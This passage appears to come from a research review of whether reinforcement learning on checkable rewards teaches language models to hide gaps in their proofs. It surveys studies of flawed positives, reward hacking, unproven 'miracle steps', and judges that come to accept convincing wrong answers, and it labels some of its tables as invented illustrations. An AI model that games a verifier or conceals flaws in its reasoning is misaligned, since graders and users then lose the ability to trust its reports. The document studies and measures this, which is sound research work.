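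Both groups trained on the DAPO problems and used similar modifications of GRPO, so the most obvious differences are the starting models and the judges. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specialises in mathematics and has less than a quarter as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B. Ding and colleagues found that several models they tried as flaw detectors flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. Judges with different standards could lead to different trends for the same solutions, and having both judges grade both runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

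Neither judge assigned the rewards in these runs, so the models had no direct incentive to satisfy either one. They could still have learned to write flawed reasoning whose errors are harder for any judge to detect. The questions in these studies also ask only for an answer, so the working differs from a proof. A jump in the working may be a shortcut not meant for a reader, whereas a jump in a proof implies that the reader should accept it.

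### Different rewards leave different flaws

The reward may have an effect even when the trend is flat, since a stricter reward might have produced a decline. Ding and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model trained to detect flawed positives, which are correct answers with flawed reasoning. In their method, a sound solution earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed positive earns 0 instead of 1.

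The penalty's effect changes as the model improves. Early in training, a group of eight might contain two sound solutions, one flawed positive and five wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.375, so the flawed positive's reward is above average and training encourages it. Later, a group with five sound solutions, one flawed positive and two wrong answers has a mean of 0.375, so training discourages the flawed positive. Under the ordinary answer check, its reward would have been above average in both groups. With the penalty, the flawed-positive share fell during training, and scores on AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions were higher than with the answer check alone.

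Here the two runs differ mainly in the reward, so the result is good evidence that training with the plain answer check left flaws that a different reward could remove. But the detector was trained on labels from Qwen3-32B, so any kind of flaw that Qwen3-32B fails to label would probably go unpenalized too.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a similar comparison and recorded the type of flaw in each solution. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy received a reward for a correct answer, and the other received a score from a model that graded the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. The table gives the number of flawed positives of each of four types.

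| Flaw in a solution with a correct answer | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step: a jump to the correct result without a derivation | 175 | 50 |
| An operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| An unproven assumption that happens to be true | 213 | 167 |
| An error that doesn't affect the final answer | 67 | 118 |

These figures compare two trained models, so they don't show whether miracle steps were more or less common in the base model. They do show that the choice of reward can change the mix of flaws as well as the total. Errors that don't affect the answer made up 10 per cent of the flaws in the table under the answer reward and 26 per cent under the rubric. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer and more detailed derivations, which leave more room for small slips. Someone checking a proof can find a slip in a written calculation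 much more easily than a missing derivation, so the mix under the rubric is better than the totals suggest.

Miracle steps also seem to be the kind of shortcut that answer checks discourage least. Mang and colleagues had the answer-trained model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other flaws. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time. The model may have memorised some answers from its pretraining text. If it can recall an answer regardless of what it has derived, a failed derivation need not reduce its reward. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for memorisation is correlational.

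Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and judged the final solutions, so the rubric-trained model could have an advantage from learning Gemini's preferences. Gemini's judgments had an F1 score of 0.90 against human labels (F1 penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms), and a separate check found no preference for the rubric-trained model.

A more detailed reward isn't always stronger. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion weights on primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. One reward was for the correct answer, and another was for the fraction of written steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. A third combined the two, with 90 per cent of the weight on the steps and 10 per cent on the answer.

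| Reward | Accuracy, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33% | 56% |
| Correct answer | 54% | 40% |
| Matching steps | 64% | 22% |
| Steps 90%, answer 10% | 61% | 60% |

According to the abstract, the step reward leads to more valid reasoning, but in the paper's results the model trained with it shows the least. It wrote long solutions that repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and GPT-4o, which labelled the errors, often found contradictions in them. Matching the reference calculations one at a time evidently doesn't ensure that they form an argument.

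The base model's reasoning was valid more often than the answer-trained model's, as we would expect if training pressure led to flawed derivations. But the evidence is weak. With 45 questions, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 16-point fall runs from a 5-point rise to a 36-point fall, and each reward had only one training run. Palandye and colleagues also describe the base model's test as direct answering without step-by-step reasoning, so its solutions may have been shorter, with fewer steps where an error could occur.

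A model can also improve its answers without becoming noticeably better at recognising errors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The researchers planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and fitted probes to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the originals using the model's internal activity. First-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. The probes' scores showed no clear trend at the main position tested, staying between 0.80 and 0.84, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

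The same method could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, with a score of 0.93, but barely at the intermediate steps. The probes could therefore detect some effects of training, so the flat result for errors is not just a failure of the method. But the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, and some changes could already have happened by then. Bangera and Gupta also did not grade the model's own derivations, and a miscalculated sum is a simpler kind of error than a missing lemma.

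### Comparisons between finished models

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied larger and more recent models on problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It calls a solution hacked if it has the correct answer but uses a guess, a search or a recalled formula in place of the step the problem is meant to test. Among correct answers, the measured share of hacked solutions ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

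For three families of models, they also followed the share of all solutions that were hacked from one version to the next:

- GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4: 49.5, 39.1 and 37.0 per cent.
- Gemini Pro 2.5, 3 and 3.1: 20.7, 14.9 and 13.4 per cent.
- Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8: 50.3, 43.2, 20.4 and 35.2 per cent.

A different judge scored each family, so the levels shouldn't be compared across families. Ren and colleagues suggest that current post-training (the stages after pretraining) reduces some shortcuts, but that a new version can reverse this progress. Their comparison cannot test this explanation, because successive versions may differ in pretraining data, size and supervised examples as well as in reinforcement learning, and the researchers had no checkpoints from between the stages.

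Some of the solutions Ren and colleagues count as hacked are not flawed derivations either. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162 and found the six. They count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But the solution is a sound proof, because a number has only one factorisation into primes and anyone can check the multiplication.

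Detection errors also make the trends less certain. A panel of three models gave the verdicts for the main comparison. When checked against labels from experts with doctorates, the panel missed 40 of 103 hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that their measured rates are lower bounds. This holds for the labelled sample, in which about a third of the solutions were hacked. But if only 10 of 100 solutions were hacked, the same error rates would give about 6 correct detections and 15 false alarms, so the measured rate would be about double the true one. The panel flagged only 2.2 per cent of all solutions to easy problems, so false alarms are evidently rarer there, but this means its error rates vary with the material.

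Mang and colleagues also tested finished models on 32 questions that their answer-trained model had answered correctly only through invalid reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were flawed positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen for their vulnerability to shortcuts, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary problems, but they show that flawed positives aren't confined to small research models.

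In an experiment that bears more directly on bluffing, Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them reply that they could not solve the problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, and the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent of the questions instead of none. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. The weights did not change, so much of the behaviour depended on the prompt's instructions and the option to decline. Anyone comparing checkpoints should therefore give each one the same explicit option to admit failure. Otherwise, a high rate of unsupported answers may partly reflect a prompt that seemed to require an answer.

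### Fewer flawed positives, more concealment

Even a clear fall in flawed positives would not show whether a model conceals its flaws more often. The flawed-positive share excludes every solution with a wrong final answer, and it counts a guess the same whether the model admits it is guessing or presents the guess as a theorem. The concealed-flaw rate includes all wrong proofs and depends on how each proof presents its flaw.

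In an invented example, two checkpoints each make 100 attempts at problems that ask for an answer and a proof.

| Invented example | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound proof | 30 | 60 |
| Correct answer, flawed proof | 20, of which 6 conceal the flaw | 15, of which 10 conceal the flaw |
| Wrong answer, flawed proof | 50, of which 8 conceal the flaw | 25, of which 6 conceal the flaw |
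| Flawed positives as a share of correct answers | 40% | 20% |
| Concealed-flaw rate | 20% (14 of 70) | 40% (16 of 40) |

The flawed-positive share halves while the concealed-flaw rate doubles. This could happen if training teaches the model to solve more problems and calculate more carefully, but the model uses stock phrases for the steps it still can't prove. A researcher who measured only the flawed positives would correctly report that the reasoning had improved, but would miss the change in how the model presents its failures.

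In Mang's study, one harmless kind of error became more common under the rubric reward, while unexplained jumps became much rarer. Someone who counted only harmless errors would conclude that the rubric had made the reasoning worse.

For this reason, the run in which reasoning improved isn't strong evidence against training pressure, and the run with a flat share isn't strong evidence for it. Neither result covers how the flawed solutions were worded. To use such runs as evidence about bluffing, researchers would need to save the flawed solutions from each checkpoint, including those with wrong answers, and classify how they present the invalid step.

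### Written proofs at three stages of training

Qu and colleagues published scores at three stages for QED-Nano, the small model trained to write olympiad proofs. The scores below are averages over three attempts on two sets of proof problems, with a set of short-answer problems for comparison.

| Checkpoint | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
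| After supervised fine-tuning on proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning on proofs | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Almost all the improvement on the first set came from imitating proofs. Reinforcement learning added half a point there, well within the variation between attempts, but nearly 12 points on the second set. It also added 10 points on short answers, although its rewards were for proofs.

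The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a finished reasoning model rather than a base model. Its developers had already trained it with an emphasis on checkable final answers. If that training had taught it to bluff, the first row would already reflect the effect. The earlier training made a large difference to its proofs. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-4B on proofs, trying several learning rates for each, the base version reached an average mark of at most 0.29 on ProofBench. The version that answers without a reasoning trace reached 2.11, and the reasoning version reached 2.85.

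The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with 685 billion weights built for writing proofs. Qu and colleagues describe its training as complex, with human judgments at several stages and meta-verifiers, which are models that check a verifier's assessments. The supervised QED-Nano could therefore have learned habits that another developer's rewards had encouraged. Qu and colleagues found that training on 4,300 correct proofs, one for each problem, worked better than training on 7,500 that included incorrect ones, and they started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint trained on the smaller set.

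Supervised fine-tuning also complicates the comparison. After it, the model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its attempt was failing, although no training example exceeded 45,000. It repeated itself or meandered until it reached the length limit. Qu and colleagues describe this as imitating the surface form of long proofs. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60 per cent of the attempts overran the limit, and later training shortened them. Some of the higher scores could therefore come from finishing more proofs, which wouldn't mean the model bluffed less, since an unfinished proof isn't a bluff.

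#### Who checked the graders?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics and graded the results in the table, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B applied the rubrics during reinforcement learning. The instructions chosen for the training grader allowed credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justified it. This should reduce the reward for calling a step "standard", provided the grader detects the missing justification.

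Before training, Qu and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's marks with human marks for 438 solutions to 22 problems. With the best of five sets of instructions, its average error was 1.21 marks on a seven-point scale. They subtracted each problem's average mark before calculating the error, because GRPO also compares answers to the same problem. If people gave two proofs for the same problem 2 and 6 marks and the grader gave them 3 and 7, the error would be zero. Marking every proof too high by the same amount therefore does little harm under GRPO. Giving 6 marks to a proof with a hidden gap and 3 to a proof that openly states the same gap would do much more harm, and the average error can't show whether the grader does this.

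After training, a member of the team reviewed proofs for 14 problems. The overall verdict was that the benchmark grader was occasionally a little generous, but the individual comments are less reassuring. On at least six of the 14 problems, the reviewer thought that Gemini's mark for QED-Nano, or the marking scheme behind it, was too lenient. Most of the disagreements were over a mark or two on proofs that had failed anyway, so the leniency would inflate the scores without changing the order of the models much.

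#### What the human comments show about concealment

The evaluator's comments also allow a small comparison of how the proofs failed. For four of the easier problems, there are comments on both the starting model and the final QED-Nano:

| Problem | Starting model | QED-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing functions with a given equation | Circular: assumed the claim because it could not refute it (1 of 7) | Miscalculated a recurrence (1 of 7) |
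| Polynomials with a given identity | Tested small examples and extrapolated (1 of 7) | Overlooked a case when comparing coefficients (4 of 7) |
| An equation in non-negative integers | Complete proof (7 of 7) | Repeated one equality without end (0 of 7) |
| A rhombus in a triangle | Assumed the triangle was isosceles (0 of 7) | Long calculation that needed an angle of 60° (0 of 7) |

In most of its failures, the starting model claimed more rigour than its proof had. It presented a few examples as a general argument and a special triangle as an arbitrary one. The final model's failures on the same problems look more like ordinary mistakes in a genuine attempt at a proof. If this pattern held more widely, concealment would have become less common after training, which is the opposite of what we would expect from training against a weak verifier.

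On a harder problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, however, QED-Nano often asserted claims without proving them, including an entire case of the argument. Its failures were more elaborate when it ran inside a program that let it revise its proofs over several rounds. On the same olympiad problem, it cited "a theorem of Bang-Egner-Zsigmondy" that the evaluator could not find. On another problem, it had to show that a function was convex, which depends on the second derivative, but it calculated the first derivative and called it the second. The evaluator described this as "quite sneaky". Both examples are hidden gaps that a reader in a hurry could miss, though neither shows an intention to deceive.

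These comments suggest that the flaws depend on difficulty, as we would expect if they came from training pressure. They can't show that reinforcement learning caused this, because there are no comments on the starting model for the harder problems, and the model also went through supervised fine-tuning between the two checkpoints. The evaluator also knew which model had written each proof, or at least compared the models by name.

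The evaluator attributes the starting model's circular arguments and unjustified simplifications to excessive optimisation for final answers. This is plausible, since assuming that a triangle is isosceles, for example, often gives the right answer to a short question. But Qu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They would have needed proofs from Qwen3-4B before and after its original reinforcement learning, and their experiments began with the finished model.

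Proof scores alone can't fill this gap, because they measure how much of each proof is right. They have risen a long way since the best model in the 2025 olympiad test earned about 30 per cent. Qu and colleagues report 58.7 and 66.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the two proof benchmarks, with Gemini grading its own work, and 56.9 and 62.6 per cent for QED-Nano when it could use about two million tokens per problem. But none of these studies had experts grade proofs from a base model, its supervised version and its reinforcement-trained version side by side, so it remains unknown whether the concealed-flaw rate rose or fell for any of these models.

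## Does reinforcement learning create a flaw or select one the base model already had?

Suppose experts graded proofs from both checkpoints and found a certain kind of hidden gap only in those from the reinforcement-trained one. Training may have created the habit of leaving such gaps, in which case the earlier checkpoint does not show it even in many samples. Or the earlier checkpoint may already have had the habit, at a rate too low for the experts to notice, and training selected it by making it more frequent. The verifier could have caused the increase in both cases, but if training only selected the habit, something before reinforcement learning must explain where it came from.

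### How many samples does it take to call a flaw absent?

If a model produces a flaw in a fraction q of its answers, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-q)^n$$

If a flaw appears in 1 per cent of a model's answers, an evaluator who draws 20 samples would miss it with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent of the time. Even a flaw that affects 14 per cent of answers would be missed about 5 per cent of the time.

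| Rate of the flaw | Missed in 20 samples | Missed in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | about 30,000 |

Reinforcement learning draws far more samples than most evaluators do. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model wrote 256 answers at each of 300 steps, or 76,800 in total. A flaw that occurs in 1 per cent of answers has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the first step. Training can therefore reward a flaw that an evaluator had reasonably concluded was absent.

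*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model's rate of reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) on coding tasks rose from 0.0 per cent before reinforcement learning to 49.8 per cent after it. The base model may already have had the flaw, although these figures suggest that training created it. A rate of 0.04 per cent would also round to 0.0, and at that rate a run of 76,800 answers would include about 31 reward hacks that training could reinforce.

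The samples also need to come from the same problems, because a flaw can be common on one problem and absent from the next. Zhang, who studied programs that passed weak tests, drew 16 samples per task before training to find the tasks where wrong programs could pass. On 74 tasks where this sampling had found none, some programs rewarded during training failed a larger set of tests. The overall share of such programs was almost unchanged, so Zhang concludes that 16 samples had been too few. On one apparently clean task, only four of the 16 programs had passed the weak tests. Finding no wrong programs among four is compatible with a true share, among those that pass, as high as 60 per cent.

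The problem is worse for written proofs because they take so long to grade. Experts who graded university-level proofs for QEDBENCH spent about 45 minutes on each, and at that pace 299 proofs would take around 224 hours. A model grader could search a larger sample and pass suspicious proofs to experts. If it detects a fraction d of the flaws, the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − qd)ⁿ. With d = 0.5, an evaluator who checked 20 samples would miss the 1 per cent flaw 90 per cent of the time. One confirmed example shows that the flaw was present, but a claim of absence depends on the number of samples and the grader's detection rate.

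### Picking the best answer without training

Even if the earlier checkpoint has the flaw, sampling alone doesn't show whether the verifier would score flawed answers higher. A second control, best-of-n selection, draws n answers to each problem from the earlier checkpoint, scores them with the verifier used in training and keeps the highest-scoring one. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, every answer it returns comes from the original model, so selection can change how often a flaw appears but cannot create one.

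In an invented example, a model attempts a hard problem. It writes a sound proof 2 per cent of the time, which the verifier always accepts. It writes a proof with a hidden gap 5 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts four in five of those. The remaining 93 per cent of the time, it writes something the verifier rejects, such as an admission of failure.

| Invented example | One sample | Best of 16 |
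|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 2% | 21% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 5% | 42% |
| Anything else | 93% | 37% |

Using the verifier to select among the base model's answers makes hidden gaps about eight times as common, rising from 5 to about 42 per cent, without changing any weights. If reinforcement learning with the same verifier produced the same rise, selection would be enough to explain it. Selection would be a less convincing explanation if the trained model's proofs hid gaps in a way that none of the base model's samples did.

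However, training can carry selection much further than best-of-16 can. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a limit on how far best-of-n can move from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. Training repeats the selection at every step, starting from the model the previous step produced. Suppose a flaw begins in one answer in 10,000 and each step raises its odds by 5 per cent. After 100 steps it appears in 1.3 per cent of answers, and after 200 steps in 63 per cent. Best-of-16 would include the flaw among its candidates on only about 0.16 per cent of problems. Training may therefore have only selected a flaw even if best-of-n fails to reproduce its rise. Steady growth during training isn't evidence that training created the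 flaw either, since repeated selection produces the same curve.

Selection also doesn't make every flaw more common. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model chose the most promising action at each turn of an agent's task. A judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and no selection setting's rate differed significantly from its baseline. This is only a rough version of the control, because the selector judged apparent progress instead of applying the final reward. But it shows that picking the best of several options doesn't necessarily favour shortcuts when they are rare and the selector doesn't prefer them.

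### Wrong programs that came before training

Zhang compared the errors of trained models with those of the models they started from. The study had two arms that differed only in the reward. The leaky arm based its reward on the few tests that came with each task, and the hardened arm used the much larger set of extra tests. Each arm trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 400 GRPO steps on the same 250 tasks, with five random seeds. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek coding model and a Llama model of similar size.

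In the leaky arm of the Qwen runs, false positives made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In the DeepSeek runs, their share fell slightly. The share of false positives among a task's passing programs before training largely predicted its share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

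Zhang's audit of the Qwen runs confirmed that 47.57 per cent of the false positives were incorrect programs, so many of the rewards did go to bad code. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. The share was initially 68.84 per cent, but it fell as successive versions of the audit rules counted fewer programs as wrong. The final figure has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent, because the errors cluster in a limited number of tasks. The share was about 45 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 63 per cent for Llama.

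Training could also have reinforced these errors. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher in the leaky arm than in the hardened arm, yet the false positives did not become more common.

To find out where the errors came from, Zhang sampled new programs from the three models before reinforcement learning, on 11 tasks with persistent false positives. Each task had a characteristic wrong output, and on nine of them that output was at least as common among the earlier models' false positives as among the trained models'. Other reasonable ways of pooling the data give a count of seven or ten. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, whereas a model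 that had learned one trick would have repeated it.

The sampling shows that the errors existed before this round of reinforcement learning. It can't show that they came from pretraining, because all three models had already been trained to follow instructions.

A run of 400 steps might be too short for exploitation to develop, so Zhang set criteria in advance for what would count as growth and trained new DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps. Neither family met the criteria. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because those runs had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole period. The Llama result is weaker, because those runs had about a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of four points.

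Zhang describes the mechanism as selection, but the tests did most of the selecting. They picked out certain errors from those the models already made, and training left the models' errors largely unchanged. This is weaker than selection by training, which would make the errors more frequent.

### Answers that became more convincing

In a different setting, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a large rise in the share of answers a judge accepted. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K word problems in a format that kept accuracy low by leaving little room for reasoning. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Preference training then favoured the answers it had accepted. After two rounds of self-play, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers to test questions, up from 72 per cent, while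 accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The results were similar across three seeds.

Wrong answers became more convincing after self-play. Zhou gave the original, unchanged judge wrong answers to a set of 128 questions, and the judge accepted 65 per cent of those produced before self-play and 89 per cent of those produced after. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the later wrong answers. On the full test set, Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48 to 57 per cent and Gemma's from 76 to 92 per cent. An otherwise identical control that rewarded the correct answer produced no such increase and raised accuracy by 3 points.

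After self-play, three judges from different families all accepted 255 answers where they had not all accepted the earlier model's answer, and in 117 of those cases none had accepted it. This could mean that training created the flaw, but the comparison covers only the answers the two checkpoints happened to give. The earlier model might have produced an equally convincing wrong answer on another attempt.

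Zhou's best-of-n experiment shows that selection can have a similar effect without training. A smaller Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true success rate. Having the judge pick the best of 16 widened the gap to 59 points but raised the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests only from 27 to 29 per cent. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a different model judging its own work had a gap of 35 points with 16 candidates.

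Zhou did not run this control on the word problems used for self-play, so we can't use it to determine how much of the rise from 72 to 94 per cent was due to selection. A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain most of it. If the judge accepted each answer independently with a probability of 72 per cent, the chance of at least one acceptable answer would be 92 per cent with two attempts and 98 per cent with three. The judge would probably reject every attempt at some questions, so the real control would need more than two or three candidates per question.

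Comparing verifiers with the same control takes little work. Zhou had an 8-billion-parameter judge solve each coding problem itself before comparing its solution with the candidate. With 16 candidates, this reduced the judge's gap from 38 to 23 points. The gap grew slightly, from 59 to 64 points, for the smallest judge, which usually solved the problems incorrectly.

The results of training also depended on chance. When Zhou repeated self-play with a Gemma model, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and did not rise in the other two. All five runs started from the same model, so a flat result in one run would not show that the starting model lacked the flaw.

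The wrong answers in the word problems were mostly tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, which are closer to convincing mistakes than to proofs that skip a step. The experiment still shows that counting wrong answers is a poor way to detect selection, because their number barely changed while the judge accepted many more of them.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

If training selects from what a model already does, the starting rate of each flaw should help to predict which one will spread. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a measure they call exposure. For a flaw that the starting model produces at rate p and the verifier accepts with probability a, the expected number of rewarded examples in a step of N answers is

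$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A flaw that appears in 3 per cent of them and passes the verifier 30 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. Another flaw that passes 90 per cent of the time but appears in only 0.3 per cent of answers has an exposure of 0.7. Exposure predicts that the first flaw will spread sooner, whereas pass rates alone would suggest the second.

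The flaws were 14 kinds of empty answer, which the original model produced 19 times in 174,760 samples. At that rate, a set of 4,000 samples would contain none of them about 65 per cent of the time. In three control runs with these rates unchanged, the model did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning to seed different starting models with different amounts of each flaw. This separated the effect of how often the starting model produced a flaw (its starting rate) from the effect of how often the judge accepted it. Models exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and the starting rate alone in two.

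In a further test, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two flaws in each model, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from one of its two factors alone, and recorded the predictions before training began. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw in all six runs.

Exposure is less useful for predicting which flaw will be most common in the final checkpoint, because that may not be the first flaw exploited in training. In several runs, another flaw later overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often. Some of these later flaws had a starting exposure of only 0.9 to 1.5, while every flaw exploited in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92.

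Seeding also prevents the study from showing how often such flaws arise naturally, but the results do show that their starting rate matters. All three seeded runs matched to control runs ended in exploitation, while none of the control runs did.

Hidden gaps would probably start with a much higher exposure than these empty answers. In an earlier invented example, 16 per cent of a supervised model's proofs concealed a flaw. If the grader passed 38 per cent of them, a step of 256 proofs would include about 16 rewarded examples, so training would reward hidden gaps from early on. For them to spread, the reward for hiding a gap must also exceed the model's average reward for its other answers to the same problem. And a threshold from one small model on short-answer mathematics can't be applied directly to proofs.

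### Searching the earlier model's samples

Reinforcement learning can also appear to create valid steps. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models trained on final answers with the models they started from. Some physics problems seemed to be solved only by the trained model, because the earlier one had got all eight of its attempts wrong. Yang checked 121 such cases from four starting models in more detail:

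| What a further check found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The earlier model solved the problem within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models tried again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had a real advantage in the physics | 3 |

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts two thirds of the time, but it will fail all 64 of 64 attempts only about 4 per cent of the time.

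Yang also looked at individual steps in solutions to 28 problems on which the trained model succeeded more often. A language model identified 26 decisive steps in the trained model's solutions, and a second reader found all 26 in the earlier model's other samples. In 17 cases, the earlier model had stated the step in a wrong solution but failed to carry it through.

Readers compared correct solutions from the trained models with wrong ones from the earlier models and listed the steps that seemed new. An author reviewed a random sample of these steps and confirmed ten, but nine of the ten also appeared elsewhere in the earlier model's samples. When Yang reversed the comparison, the earlier models seemed to have almost as many steps that the trained ones lacked. Many steps therefore probably seemed new only because the readers compared too few solutions.

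Researchers could adapt this search to concealed flaws. One reader would describe how a proof from the trained model hides its gap. Another would look for the same move in many proofs of that problem from the earlier checkpoint, without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers should also run the search in reverse, starting with flaws from the earlier checkpoint and looking for them in the trained model's proofs, to find out how often sampling alone makes a flaw look new.

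The models in Yang's study had already learned to write long reasoning traces, mostly from examples by stronger models. A step in their samples therefore predates their own reinforcement learning, but it may have come from a stronger model's reinforcement learning.

There is also evidence that selection does more than sharpen the base model's existing preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a Qwen base model whose accuracy on AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent after GRPO. Sampling that favoured the base model's most likely answers brought no consistent improvement on these problems. They then had the base model generate each answer, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from GRPO.

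Such small changes can make an answer look entirely new. Suppose the trained model makes ten choices, each of which the base model would make 30 per cent of the time. The base model would make all ten with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000, so the full combination would be hard to find in its samples even though each choice is common. A researcher who looks for a phrase such as "by a standard argument" could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning selected an existing flaw, while one who looks for a complete five-page proof with the same hidden gap could conclude that it created a new one. Researchers need to decide in advance whether they are looking for a phrase, a way of hiding a gap or a whole argument.

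### When exploitation keeps growing

Not every kind of reward produces a flat series like Zhang's. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many the answer met. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models rechecked the answers but did not affect training.

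Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier credited at that checkpoint but not at the previous one. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

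The result was similar for larger Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights on the medical questions, where the share rose by about 25 points under the weak verifier.

Part of this rise could happen without any increase in exploitation. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are false early in training and 39 of 60 are false later, the share rises from 39 to 65 per cent only because genuine improvements have become rarer. But the weak verifier's reward also kept rising sharply while the panel's levelled off, so the total amount of undeserved credit must have grown.

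Even so, the growth looks more like selection than creation. GPT-4o-mini had already wrongly credited 10 per cent of the medical criteria and 20 per cent of the scientific ones in answers from the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training produced more errors but barely changed their mix. Of 53,447 cases, 36 per cent involved a criterion the answer only partly met, 35 per cent involved content the answer left unstated, and 29 per cent involved a related claim in place of the required one.

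Unstated content is the closest of these categories to a hidden gap in a proof. It includes answers that make the right claim but omit the required reason. But the categories describe what the verifier overlooked, and it could overlook the same kind of thing in answers with quite different wording. A stable mix of categories is therefore only indirect evidence that the form of the answers stayed the same.

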